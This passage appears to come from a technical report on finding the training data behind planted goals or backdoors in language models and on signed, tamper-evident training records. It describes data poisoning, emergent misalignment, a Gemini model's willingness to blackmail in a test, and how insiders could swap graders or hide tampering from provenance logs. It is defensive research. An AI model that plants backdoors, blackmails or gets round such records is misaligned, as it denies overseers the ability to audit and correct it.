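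For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. TracIn adds up how closely the two gradients align at several checkpoints, which is another reason for a developer to keep checkpoints. *TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients first. The formula also assumes that training had reached a minimum and that removing the example would change the model only slightly. The first assumption is doubtful for large language models, and the second would fail if investigators removed thousands of examples at once.

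These methods are still expensive. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) needed 128 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, or about $320, to score 378,341 training examples for a model with 7 billion weights. At the same cost per document, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost $2.7 million. A large company could pay that to investigate a serious incident, but scoring a frontier model's training data would cost much more.

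The scores for individual documents are also noisy. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to find which parts of Olmo 3's training text supported its social reasoning. They found the document scores too unreliable for this, so they looked at whole regions of the text instead. Knowing the region might help identify a bad data supplier, but not 250 poisoned documents scattered over the web.

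Different attribution methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. This is a particular concern when a company investigates its own executives. Investigators could reduce the risk by choosing their methods before seeing any scores, and by retraining the model to check the result.

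### Tracing poisoned images

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to trace an attack back to the training data that caused it. They poisoned models that classified images or detected malware. In a typical attack, they put a yellow square on some training images and gave them a false label, so that the trained model would give that label to any image with a yellow square. The investigator started with the model, the full training set and one input that the attack had caused the model to misclassify.

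The method looks for the training data behind a wrong answer by ruling out examples that didn't cause it. It first estimates how each example affects the weights, and uses these estimates to divide the examples into two groups. Then it makes a copy of the model forget one group, by training the copy to give no definite answer on those examples while keeping its performance on the rest. If the copy is at least as confident as the original in the wrong answer, the forgotten group wasn't responsible. The method discards that group, divides the remaining examples, and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more.

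Across nine tests, the method's precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) was at least 98.4%, and its recall (the share of poisoned examples it flagged) was at least 96.8%. The simplest attack used 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000. At the reported rates, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean images. Shan and colleagues emphasise precision because a false alarm could lead to a false accusation. On the same attack, an ordinary influence function had precision and recall below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the influence function had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

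These results are much better than any achieved with language models, but the task was easier. In the tests with false labels, a tenth of the data was poisoned, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a language model. The investigator also had an input that was certain to trigger the attack, and a classifier's wrong label is easier to define than a language model's loyalty.

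The idea of testing examples in groups may still be useful, because one poisoned example may have too little influence to measure by itself.

### From a suspicious answer to a retrained model

Xiao and Aranguri's study is probably the best worked example of a complete search in a language model. They used OLMo 2 because they needed the training data and the checkpoints from before and after each stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release, which includes both.

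The finished model answered some harmful requests when they came with a harmless instruction. For example, a user might ask for something hurtful to yell at their parents and add "no more than 50 words". The model complied with such requests about 7% of the time, but nearly always refused them without the added instruction. The earlier checkpoint, taken after supervised fine-tuning, almost always refused both kinds.

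So the fault had to come from the training stage between the two checkpoints, in which the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. Comparing the checkpoints had narrowed the search from more than three billion documents to these pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri then collected 150 prompts that brought out the fault. For each prompt, they ran a harmful answer and a harmless answer through the earlier checkpoint and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They averaged these differences to get a fingerprint of the fault. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the fingerprint. This took 12 GPU hours and cost about $30.

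In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs were the wrong way round, but nobody had planted them. Ai2 had taken answers from 20 different models and used GPT-4o to choose the best, and GPT-4o sometimes chose the harmful one.

To check that these pairs had caused the fault, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and trained again from the earlier checkpoint.

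| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 at random | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest by a gradient method | 5.78% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest by a language model that read them for toxicity | 3.61% |
| Remove the 30,000 closest to the fingerprint | 2.86% |
| Keep those 30,000 but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 1.66% |
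| Remove every pair whose preferred answer came from one of the four most suspicious models | 1.17% to 3.28%, depending on the ranking method |

Any change to the data may alter the model a little, so the comparison with random removal is essential. Random removals of different sizes gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so a difference of about one point means little. The drop to 2.86% is well outside that range, which is good evidence that the highest-ranked pairs helped cause the fault. Xiao and Aranguri had to remove 8% of the data to get this drop, so it is weak evidence against any particular pair.

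When they removed only 3,000 pairs, the language model that read the pairs did better than the fingerprint, with 3.48% against 5.13%. An investigator who wants a short list of suspect pairs might do better to have a model read the data, at least when the harm is visible in the text.

The last row of the table shows why it is useful to record which model wrote each answer. With those labels, Xiao and Aranguri could remove everything from a few bad sources, and the best version of this worked better than any removal of individual pairs.

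Developers could narrow a search further with more checkpoints. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* scores OLMo's expressed values at successive checkpoints to see when they change. If a behaviour appeared at one point in a run and stayed, investigators with 1,000 checkpoints could find which two it appeared between by testing about ten, halving the range each time. This wouldn't work if the behaviour developed gradually, or if investigators didn't know how to bring it out.

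### Searching without a symptom

Xiao and Aranguri started with a random sample of real user prompts rather than a user's complaint. They compared the changes in the model's answers with what the training pairs would have taught it, then grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. One group contained bold headings, another long replies to short greetings, and a third harmful requests that the finished model had begun to answer. A person still had to decide which groups mattered. Ai2 reports that the research company Goodfire has also used the same open record to predict changes in behaviour before a full training run.

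This helps only with faults that ordinary prompts bring out, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the sample. The tools in *Chunky Post-Training* also have to bring out a behaviour before they can trace it. Investigators with no symptom to trace have to go back to reading the data for anything suspicious.

### When removing the suspects changes nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned a partly trained version on about 25,000 examples and chose seven habits that it picked up, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, answers friendly to the Chinese government, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This worked no better than removing examples at random for nearly every habit,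 with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests.

Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, used "valid" together with a word like "feelings". Yet removing the 2,500 examples that each method ranked highest did not make the model use this wording any less. Deleting the bold formatting from the training data didn't stop the model from using bold either. When Rosser and Lee trained on coding problems alone, all seven habits except refusal still appeared to some degree.

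The researchers suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, as parts of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning would bring out. If so, the methods couldn't have found the cause in the fine-tuning data, because it wasn't there. But the study used a shortened form of training on 1% of the usual data, so the full process might give different results.

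The same methods did much better when Rosser and Lee planted the cause themselves. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. This caused *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely, and 18.7% of its test answers were misaligned. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove. The misalignment rate was 13.9% after random removal and 12.2% after removal by an influence-function method. It fell to zero when a language model read the examples and chose which to remove, because the language model found 97% of the bad advice. Real investigators would not know how many examples to remove, and poison would rarely make up half of their data.

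If an insider planted a goal through a set of strange conversations, like those of Lamerton and Roger, it would probably be closer to the bad financial advice, and removing the conversations should weaken it. A goal planted as a slight political tilt throughout the data would be closer to the habits that Rosser and Lee couldn't remove, two of which were political.

Retraining a model without suspect examples can also make those examples look harmless when they are not. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* compares the training of Olmo with that of Google's Gemini, and traces two faults in a Gemini model largely to the teacher model that wrote its fine-tuning answers. The faults were confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove the faults, but having a different teacher answer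 the same prompts did. Perhaps the old teacher's remaining answers still passed on the trait, as in subliminal learning, while the new answers taught the model something else.

### Behaviour taught by rewards

In reinforcement learning, the training text includes the model's own attempts, called rollouts, and the harm may come from how those attempts are scored. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether standard attribution methods could identify the rollouts that had been rewarded for a planted habit. He trained a small Qwen model to answer "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Ten written examples introduced the habit. Then, for the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT.

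At first the methods appeared to work, finding those rollouts more than four times as often as chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about QZXBT, did about as well. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing if they all score the same. The bonus created differences, so steps with a bonus tended to produce larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than a random ranking.

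Nautiyal then compared single rollouts, correcting for how natural the text was. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the main method ranked a rollout containing QZXBT above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With a new set of rollouts from the second run's model, the 62% fell to 53%. An investigator with only one run could easily have taken the 62% at face value.

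Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, very similar experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number at random had no effect. But Nautiyal already knew which rollouts to remove. In a real case, the comparison of reward scores that OpenAI used to find its goblins would probably be a better way to choose suspect rollouts, because it is based directly on the rewards.

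Nautiyal's own training logs kept a hash of each rollout instead of its text. The hashes could have confirmed that a stored copy was genuine, but he had no copies, so he couldn't study the original rollouts individually and had to generate new ones from a saved checkpoint.

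## Atlas: signed, append-only records of a training pipeline

The searches described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the records. But someone who planted a goal would have good reason to alter them, and ordinary logs are easy to change. Atlas, a design from Intel Labs, is meant to make such changes detectable. It combines methods that web browsers and software publishers already use with a security feature of Intel's processors.

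### Hash chains and Merkle trees

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a file no longer matches its hash, the hash can't show what changed or restore the old version.

A list of hashes gives little protection if the attacker can edit the list too. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an attacker alters entry 400. Its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 401. The attacker can update entry 401, but that changes its hash too, so entry 402 also needs updating, and so on to the end. A computer could redo all 600 later entries in well under a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone beyond the attacker's reach has a copy of the last hash. That 32-byte copy is enough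 to detect a change anywhere in the log.

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A *Merkle tree*, or hash tree, makes this much faster. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash is left. This last hash, the *root*, changes if any entry changes.

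Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposes such a tree for training records and sets out how to check an entry. Let *a*₀ be the entry's hash and *b*₀ the hash next to it. The auditor calculates

*a*₁ = *H*(*a*₀ | *b*₀), *a*₂ = *H*(*a*₁ | *b*₁), and so on,

where *H* is the hash function, the bar means joining two values end to end, and each *b* is the neighbour at that level. If the last result equals the root, the entry is in the tree. The list of neighbours is an *inclusion proof*. Thirty levels of pairing are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or 1,073,741,824, and the proof needs one neighbour per level. So proving that an entry is among about a billion takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to see any of the other entries.

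Finally, the operator signs the root, so that one signature covers every entry in the tree. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

The best-established system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to confirm that they have reached, for example, the real google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, attackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs, built as Merkle trees, to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates unless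 they come with signed promises from the logs' operators to include them.

The logs make it hard for an authority to keep a bad certificate secret, though they don't stop it from issuing one. In September 2015, Google found an entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued the certificate during internal testing. Symantec dismissed the employees involved.

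Google recognised the entry as wrong because it knew which certificates it had asked for. A training log also needs readers who know which entries to expect. For example, the person responsible for a dataset could receive a notice whenever somebody logged a new version of it, and would know at once whether the change was theirs.

A dishonest log operator could also try to alter or remove an old entry. A *consistency proof* lets others detect this by checking that the newer tree still contains everything in the older one, in the same order. In the simplest case, a log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root of the four new entries, so the operator only has to supply the second value. Anyone who kept the old root can compute this hash, and it won't match the new root if an old entry has changed. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes.

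Consistency proofs can't prevent a *split view*, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different people. An AI company could show its auditors a log containing the approved grader while its engineers worked from a log containing the real one. Each log would be consistent, so both groups would receive valid proofs. They would discover the difference only by comparing roots. Browsers reduce this risk by asking for promises from logs run by different organisations.

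Some newer logs use *witnesses*, independent organisations that each keep the latest root they have signed. A witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the old one. Suppose there are five witnesses, and auditors accept a root only if three have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

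Witnesses handle only hashes, so an AI company could use outside witnesses without showing them any training data. It would have to send them roots often, because if it sent one a day, an insider would have up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

### A manifest for one reinforcement-learning run

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) suggests what a developer should sign for each training run: the data, code, installed software, settings, random seeds, processor type, and details such as the start time and the hash of the finished model. The list doesn't name graders, which would be a serious omission for reinforcement learning.

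Here is a short manifest for an imaginary run that teaches a model to program. The hashes are invented, and each is shortened from 64 characters to four.

| No. | Input | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting checkpoint | 7c1e |
| 2 | Programming problems, in order | b04d |
| 3 | Environment in which the model runs its code | 91fa |
| 4 | Grader that runs the tests | 3d62 |
| 5 | Grader for style, including its weights and instructions | e8a5 |
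| 6 | Training code and installed libraries | 05bc |
| 7 | Settings and random seeds | 6f17 |
| 8 | Signed record of the fine-tuning run that produced the starting checkpoint | d2c9 |

Suppose an engineer replaces the style grader with one that gives slightly higher scores to programs that use a certain company's products. The changed hashes are in bold.

| Level of the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
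| Items 1 to 8 | 7c1e, b04d, 91fa, 3d62, e8a5, 05bc, 6f17, d2c9 | 7c1e, b04d, 91fa, 3d62, **4b90**, 05bc, 6f17, d2c9 |
| Pairs | a6f3, 58d1, c37e, 1b08 | a6f3, 58d1, **92ad**, 1b08 |
| Groups of four | ee41, 7a5c | ee41, **0fd6** |
| Root | 34b9 | **c812** |

Four of the 15 hashes change. A reviewer who compares the two roots sees that something changed and can follow the bold hashes down to item 5 in three steps. The signature on the old root isn't valid for the new one.

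If the engineer made the swap before the run, an accurate manifest will contain 4b90, which isn't the hash of the approved grader. If the engineer changed the archived copy after the run, the copy will no longer match the manifest. Either way, the reviewer learns that the grader changed but not whether the change was harmful, because correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would also produce a completely different hash. To find out, the reviewer would have to compare the two versions, so the developer must keep both.

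When the run ends, the developer signs a second record with the hashes of the finished checkpoint, the rollouts and their scores. This record also includes the root of the first manifest, so attaching the results to a different list of inputs later would break the link.

### How Atlas records a pipeline

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this kind of record from one run to a model's whole history, including stages such as cleaning a dataset and fine-tuning. It is meant for models that pass through several organisations, where one might supply the data, another rent out the machines and a third host the finished weights.

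1. A program called the *attestation client* hashes every input. A verification service compares the hashes with a list of approved ones and checks who signed the inputs' own records.
2. The stage runs in a protected part of the computer, while the client records changes to the data, settings and weights.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs a statement that links them to the inputs. The statement also contains the hash of each input's own signed statement.
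4. The client adds the statement to an append-only log built as a Merkle tree.

The hashes in step 3 let an investigator work backwards from a released model. The model's statement identifies the statement for its fine-tuning data, which identifies the one for the raw text, and so on. If someone removed or altered any of these statements, the hashes would stop matching at that point. Atlas can also keep a separate tree for each pipeline and include the root of the earlier tree in the later one, so an investigator doesn't have to search one enormous log.

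Spoczynski and colleagues built the prototype mostly from existing parts. Kubeflow, an open-source program for running machine-learning pipelines, ran the stages. For the Atlas log, they modified Rekor, a public log for software signatures, to reject records without valid signatures and attestations. The client ran as a separate program beside the training code, so the training code needed few changes.

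### What hardware attestation adds

An administrator can normally read and change any program on a server. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of recent Intel server processors, runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the rest of the server's software can't read or alter. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the software being loaded and can then sign a statement of those hashes, called an *attestation*. If somebody altered the training program beforehand, the attestation would contain the wrong hash. TDX would also block attempts to change the program from outside the virtual machine during the run.

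The attestation shows only which program ran, so it would still be valid if reviewers had approved training code with a hidden line that fetched extra data.

Atlas also covers only part of the hardware a large run needs. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as an unsolved problem for their design and leave training across several protected machines to future work. A frontier model trains on thousands of GPUs across many machines. Nvidia now sells GPUs with their own protected mode, but a developer would still have to connect the attestations from all of them.

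Atlas also leaves physical attacks out of scope. This matters more for an AI company's own data centre than for a rented server, because an insider may have physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server recover the secret keys used for attestation. The attacker could then sign attestations for programs that had never run in a protected machine.

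Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype made training less than 8% longer in every case, mostly because it had to create the manifests. Their later article for Intel, *Building Trust in AI*, puts the extra time at 6% to 8%, including signing, updating the log and attesting the hardware. On a 30-day run, 8% would add 2.4 days, which many developers would resent.

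A frontier run might lose a smaller share of its time to hashing, because the work depends on the number of bytes and not on how much computation the GPUs do with them. A checkpoint with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes. One processor core hashing two gigabytes a second would take about 17 minutes to process it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a Microsoft Research paper by Stokes, England and Kane, proposes dividing large files into chunks and hashing each separately. Spreading the chunks over 100 cores would cut the time to about ten seconds.

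The Atlas figures are preliminary and measure only speed. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the design would resist various attacks, but they don't report trying any on the prototype.

A related project, AICert, does work with GPUs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to measure the software on the machine and bind the training inputs to the finished weights. At that time it handled only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that someone checking the certificate could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but acknowledge that the project hadn't yet addressed poisoned data or models. The second statement is the accurate one, because a certificate can prove that a certain dataset went into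 the model but not that the dataset was free of poison. Berghoff makes the same distinction about his own scheme.

### Model Signing, SLSA and C2PA

Developers who want signed records don't have to start with Atlas, because several standards already cover parts of the problem.

| Standard | What the signature covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of hashes of the model's files | How the publisher trained the model |
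| SLSA | A statement of which build system made a file, and from what source | Whether the source or the build system was already compromised |
| C2PA | A manifest of claims about a file's origin, edits and ingredients | Whether the claims were true when somebody signed them |
| Atlas | The inputs and outputs of each stage, with an attestation of the software | Whether approved data or code was harmful |

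OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed Model Signing so that people who download a model can check that they have the publisher's files. Nvidia signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of compressed language models. But companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. This changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer matches, and the company has to record the compression as another stage and sign its output.

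SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is more widely used for ordinary software. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has let publishers attach SLSA records to their packages since 2023. Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that some developers were beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuned models.

The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, started with photography and journalism, where a signed manifest can record which camera took a picture and the edits made to it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these manifests to models, with datasets and model files as "ingredients". Atlas uses the C2PA format, but Spoczynski and colleagues found so little automatic support for machine learning that they wrote about 2,300 lines of code to create and check the manifests. This work doesn't show that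 any frontier developer signs a complete record of its training.

Intel has released some of Atlas as a free tool. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller warned in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance* that the first version was not for production use. Intel Labs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0* adds support for Model Signing, so a developer can now produce both kinds of record with one program.

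In Intel's description of the workflow, the tool creates the signed record after a stage such as fine-tuning has finished. This is weaker than the original design, in which the client checks the inputs first. An insider could replace a poisoned dataset with a clean one after training but before signing, and the tool would sign the clean one. Users can also store the manifests as ordinary files instead of in a log. Anyone with the signing key could then delete a manifest and sign a new one, and there would be no earlier root to reveal the change.

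### How an insider could get around the record

Atlas treats machine operators, model repositories and data suppliers as possible attackers. It trusts whoever runs the log and the verification service, and it assumes that everyone protects their keys. At a large AI company, teams in the same building could fill all of these roles, and one administrator might have access to several teams' systems. A company that adopted Atlas without separating the roles would lose much of the protection.

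An insider could also sign a record that was false from the start. Stokes and colleagues mention insiders as a threat, and in their system the creator of a dataset signs its manifest before anyone trains on it. This protects the dataset from later changes, but somebody on the creator's team could poison the data before the manifest is signed and describe it as "customer support conversations", and every hash and signature would still be valid.

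The training code could also misreport what it loaded. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that produces signed records of training, avoids this by running only a fixed procedure, so users can't add custom scripts or new machine-learning software. A frontier developer could hardly accept this restriction, since its researchers constantly change the training code.

It might be more practical to move the recording out of the researchers' reach. The storage system could hash every file it sends to a run, and the network could block all other sources. Researchers could change their code freely but couldn't load a dataset without leaving a record. They could still write code that generates poisoned examples during the run, so someone would have to review the code too.

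An insider might also swap the model, for instance by giving the finished checkpoint extra training that nobody logged. The company's servers would reject the substitute if they loaded only weights whose hash came at the end of a complete, signed chain. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest combining Atlas with in-toto, a standard that lets a software owner specify who must carry out each step and in what order. This would also catch a skipped safety stage. But the company has to make this check on the servers that customers use. Otherwise the log could be as misleading as a published copy of Grok's instructions that didn't match the ones in use.

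Unlogged experiments are harder to notice, such as an insider's trial runs to find which list of numbers best passes on a hidden trait. The company could compare the training log with its separate record of GPU use and ask about any hours that don't match a logged run. This should reveal an unrecorded run of several weeks, but the company could easily mistake a small fine-tuning job for ordinary testing.

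An insider might also steal a colleague's signing key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes "keyless" signing, in which a certificate ties each signature to the signer's identity and the signature is recorded in the Rekor log. The signer has no permanent key to steal, so the insider would need to take over the colleague's account instead. The colleague could also see the false signature in the log.

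This doesn't help if the real owner of an account abuses it. The company could require signatures from two people in different departments, which would stop a single dishonest engineer but probably not an executive who could instruct both to sign. The log would at least preserve the signers' names, and outside witnesses would prevent the executive from altering the record later. For example, if the witnesses hold the roots from March, nobody can add an approval in June and make it look as though it was logged in March.

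### SolarWinds and the limits of a valid signature

In 2020, the American company SolarWinds sent out updates for Orion, its program for managing computer networks, that contained a backdoor. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had broken into the company's *build system*, which turns source code into the finished program. When a build of Orion started, their malware replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished.

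SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it found nothing wrong. The attack became public in December 2020, about nine months after the first of these updates, because the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network.

If SolarWinds had hashed the source file before and after the build, it would have got the approved hash both times. Malware on a training cluster could similarly replace the style grader in the example manifest just as the run loaded it, then restore the original a minute later. A manifest based on the files in storage would list e8a5, even though the grader with hash 4b90 had scored every rollout. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises a legitimate training cluster can produce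 a backdoored checkpoint with a valid chain of attestations. Anyone who relies on that chain trusts the people and machines that signed it.

The developer can make the swap harder by hashing the copy of the grader that the run has loaded into the protected virtual machine's memory, instead of the copy in storage. Malware elsewhere on the server then couldn't change the grader after it was hashed. But this would fail if the malware was in a library that the developer had already approved as part of the virtual machine.

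Other people can check ordinary software without relying on the original build system, by compiling the same source code on a different machine and comparing the hash of the result with the published one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a figure that about 96.9% of packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical. If outsiders had been able to rebuild Orion from its approved source, their copy wouldn't have matched the one that SolarWinds signed. The same comparison usually fails for AI models even without tampering because, as Aguirre and Millet point out, two training runs with identical code and data can produce different weights.

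## Making a training run repeatable

Two training runs with the same inputs end with different weights mostly because of rounding. If a developer could remove these differences, a matching hash would be strong evidence that the recorded inputs produced the released model.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The numbers that 32 bits can represent near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. In the second calculation, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1.

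Many sums in training have thousands of terms, and adding them in a different order can change the total because of rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes an example with eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. All were extremely close to zero, but even differences this small would give different hashes.

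Large models often use 16-bit numbers, which round more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256.

### What changes the order

A GPU adds up a long list of numbers by dividing it among many small processors. If each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. Most GPU software now combines the shares in a fixed order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time.

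Different types of GPU divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights when they repeated training on the same type of GPU, but different weights on different types, even with the same software, seed and data order.

The choice of *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, also affects repeatability. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of a way to save memory in language models, a model run twice on the same input gave exactly the same numbers at only 30% of positions. Turning on the "deterministic" mode of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, did not help. The researchers traced the problem to one kernel for attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones. After they disabled that kernel, every position matched.

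A GPU usually processes several examples together in a *batch*, and the software may divide the sums differently for a batch of four than for a batch of 64. An example's result can therefore depend on how many others share its batch. In the same study, only 20 of 32 texts came out the same when generated one at a time as when generated in batches, although all 32 should have matched in exact arithmetic.

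Long runs also stop when hardware fails, and they may resume on a different number of GPUs. This changes how the GPUs combine their results and, with many data loaders, which examples come next. Restoring the random seed may not be enough to repeat the run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each produce different random numbers from the same seed.

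These differences start small but tend to grow, because each training step begins with the weights from the step before. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes short test runs with the same starting model, seed and settings. The measured error of two such runs matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward.

### How tampering can hide in the noise

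Suppose a developer suspects that an employee slipped extra examples into a training run. The developer repeats the run from the record and gets different weights. Extra examples would cause this, but so would a different GPU or a restart, so the employee can blame any mismatch on one of those.

The developer could instead measure how far apart the two sets of weights are. It could repeat the run several times to learn how much honest runs differ, then treat any larger difference as suspicious. This might catch a large change, but an insider could measure the same range and try to stay inside it. A backdoor that needs only 250 documents might well stay within that range. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged records under an earlier scheme, *proof-of-learning*, which compared weights in this way. With a stricter limit, the developer would start to accuse people whose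 runs were honest.

An insider could also add to the noise on purpose, for example by turning off a setting that fixes the order of operations. This would look like an ordinary attempt to make training faster.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues showed early on that two different GPUs could produce exactly the same model. They considered a small company that pays a service to train a model, becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the work.

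1. The service does each operation in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. Different GPUs usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, and the rounding removes those.
2. Sometimes a result is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so one GPU would round it up and another down. The service records which way it rounded results that might be this close.
3. The auditor repeats the training on another GPU. If a result rounds the other way, the auditor follows the recorded decision.
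4. Both sides hash the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots differ, they follow the differing hashes down the tree to the first interval where they disagree.

Rounding to whole numbers shows why the second step is necessary. If the original GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the results round to 2 and 3, so rounding increases the difference from 0.0002 to 1. If the original rounding direction, "down", is in the record, the auditor can also round down to 2.

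The fourth step makes a dispute cheap to settle, because a judge has to rerun only the interval where the two sides first disagree.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. They used three types of Nvidia GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The final weights matched exactly for every pairing of service and auditor. When the auditor rounded without following the recorded decisions, the two models' weights still diverged.

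The service took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long to train the models, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the rounding record took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as proof-of-learning would require, would have taken 2.78 gigabytes each time. Even so, one pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare at 512 tokens per step would take about 2,150 steps and produce 43 gigabytes of rounding records. The auditor needed at most nine in every 100 million recorded decisions, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

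The method would be hard to use on a frontier model. Developers mostly train these models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because AI chips process such numbers many times faster than 64-bit ones. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines to future work.

A dishonest service could exploit the record by choosing which way to round close results. Twenty such choices would give it about a million possible models. But all of them would come from the approved data and settings, so the service couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way. Srivastava and colleagues also found that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than a different order of data did. Trying many random seeds and keeping the model it liked best would therefore give a service more freedom than adjusting the rounding, so the client should fix the seed before training starts.

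### Repeating pre-training at a larger scale

In September 2026, Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of strangers' computers, released Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues report training it on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They claim that anyone can repeat any step of the pre-training and get exactly the same bits, whether on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip.

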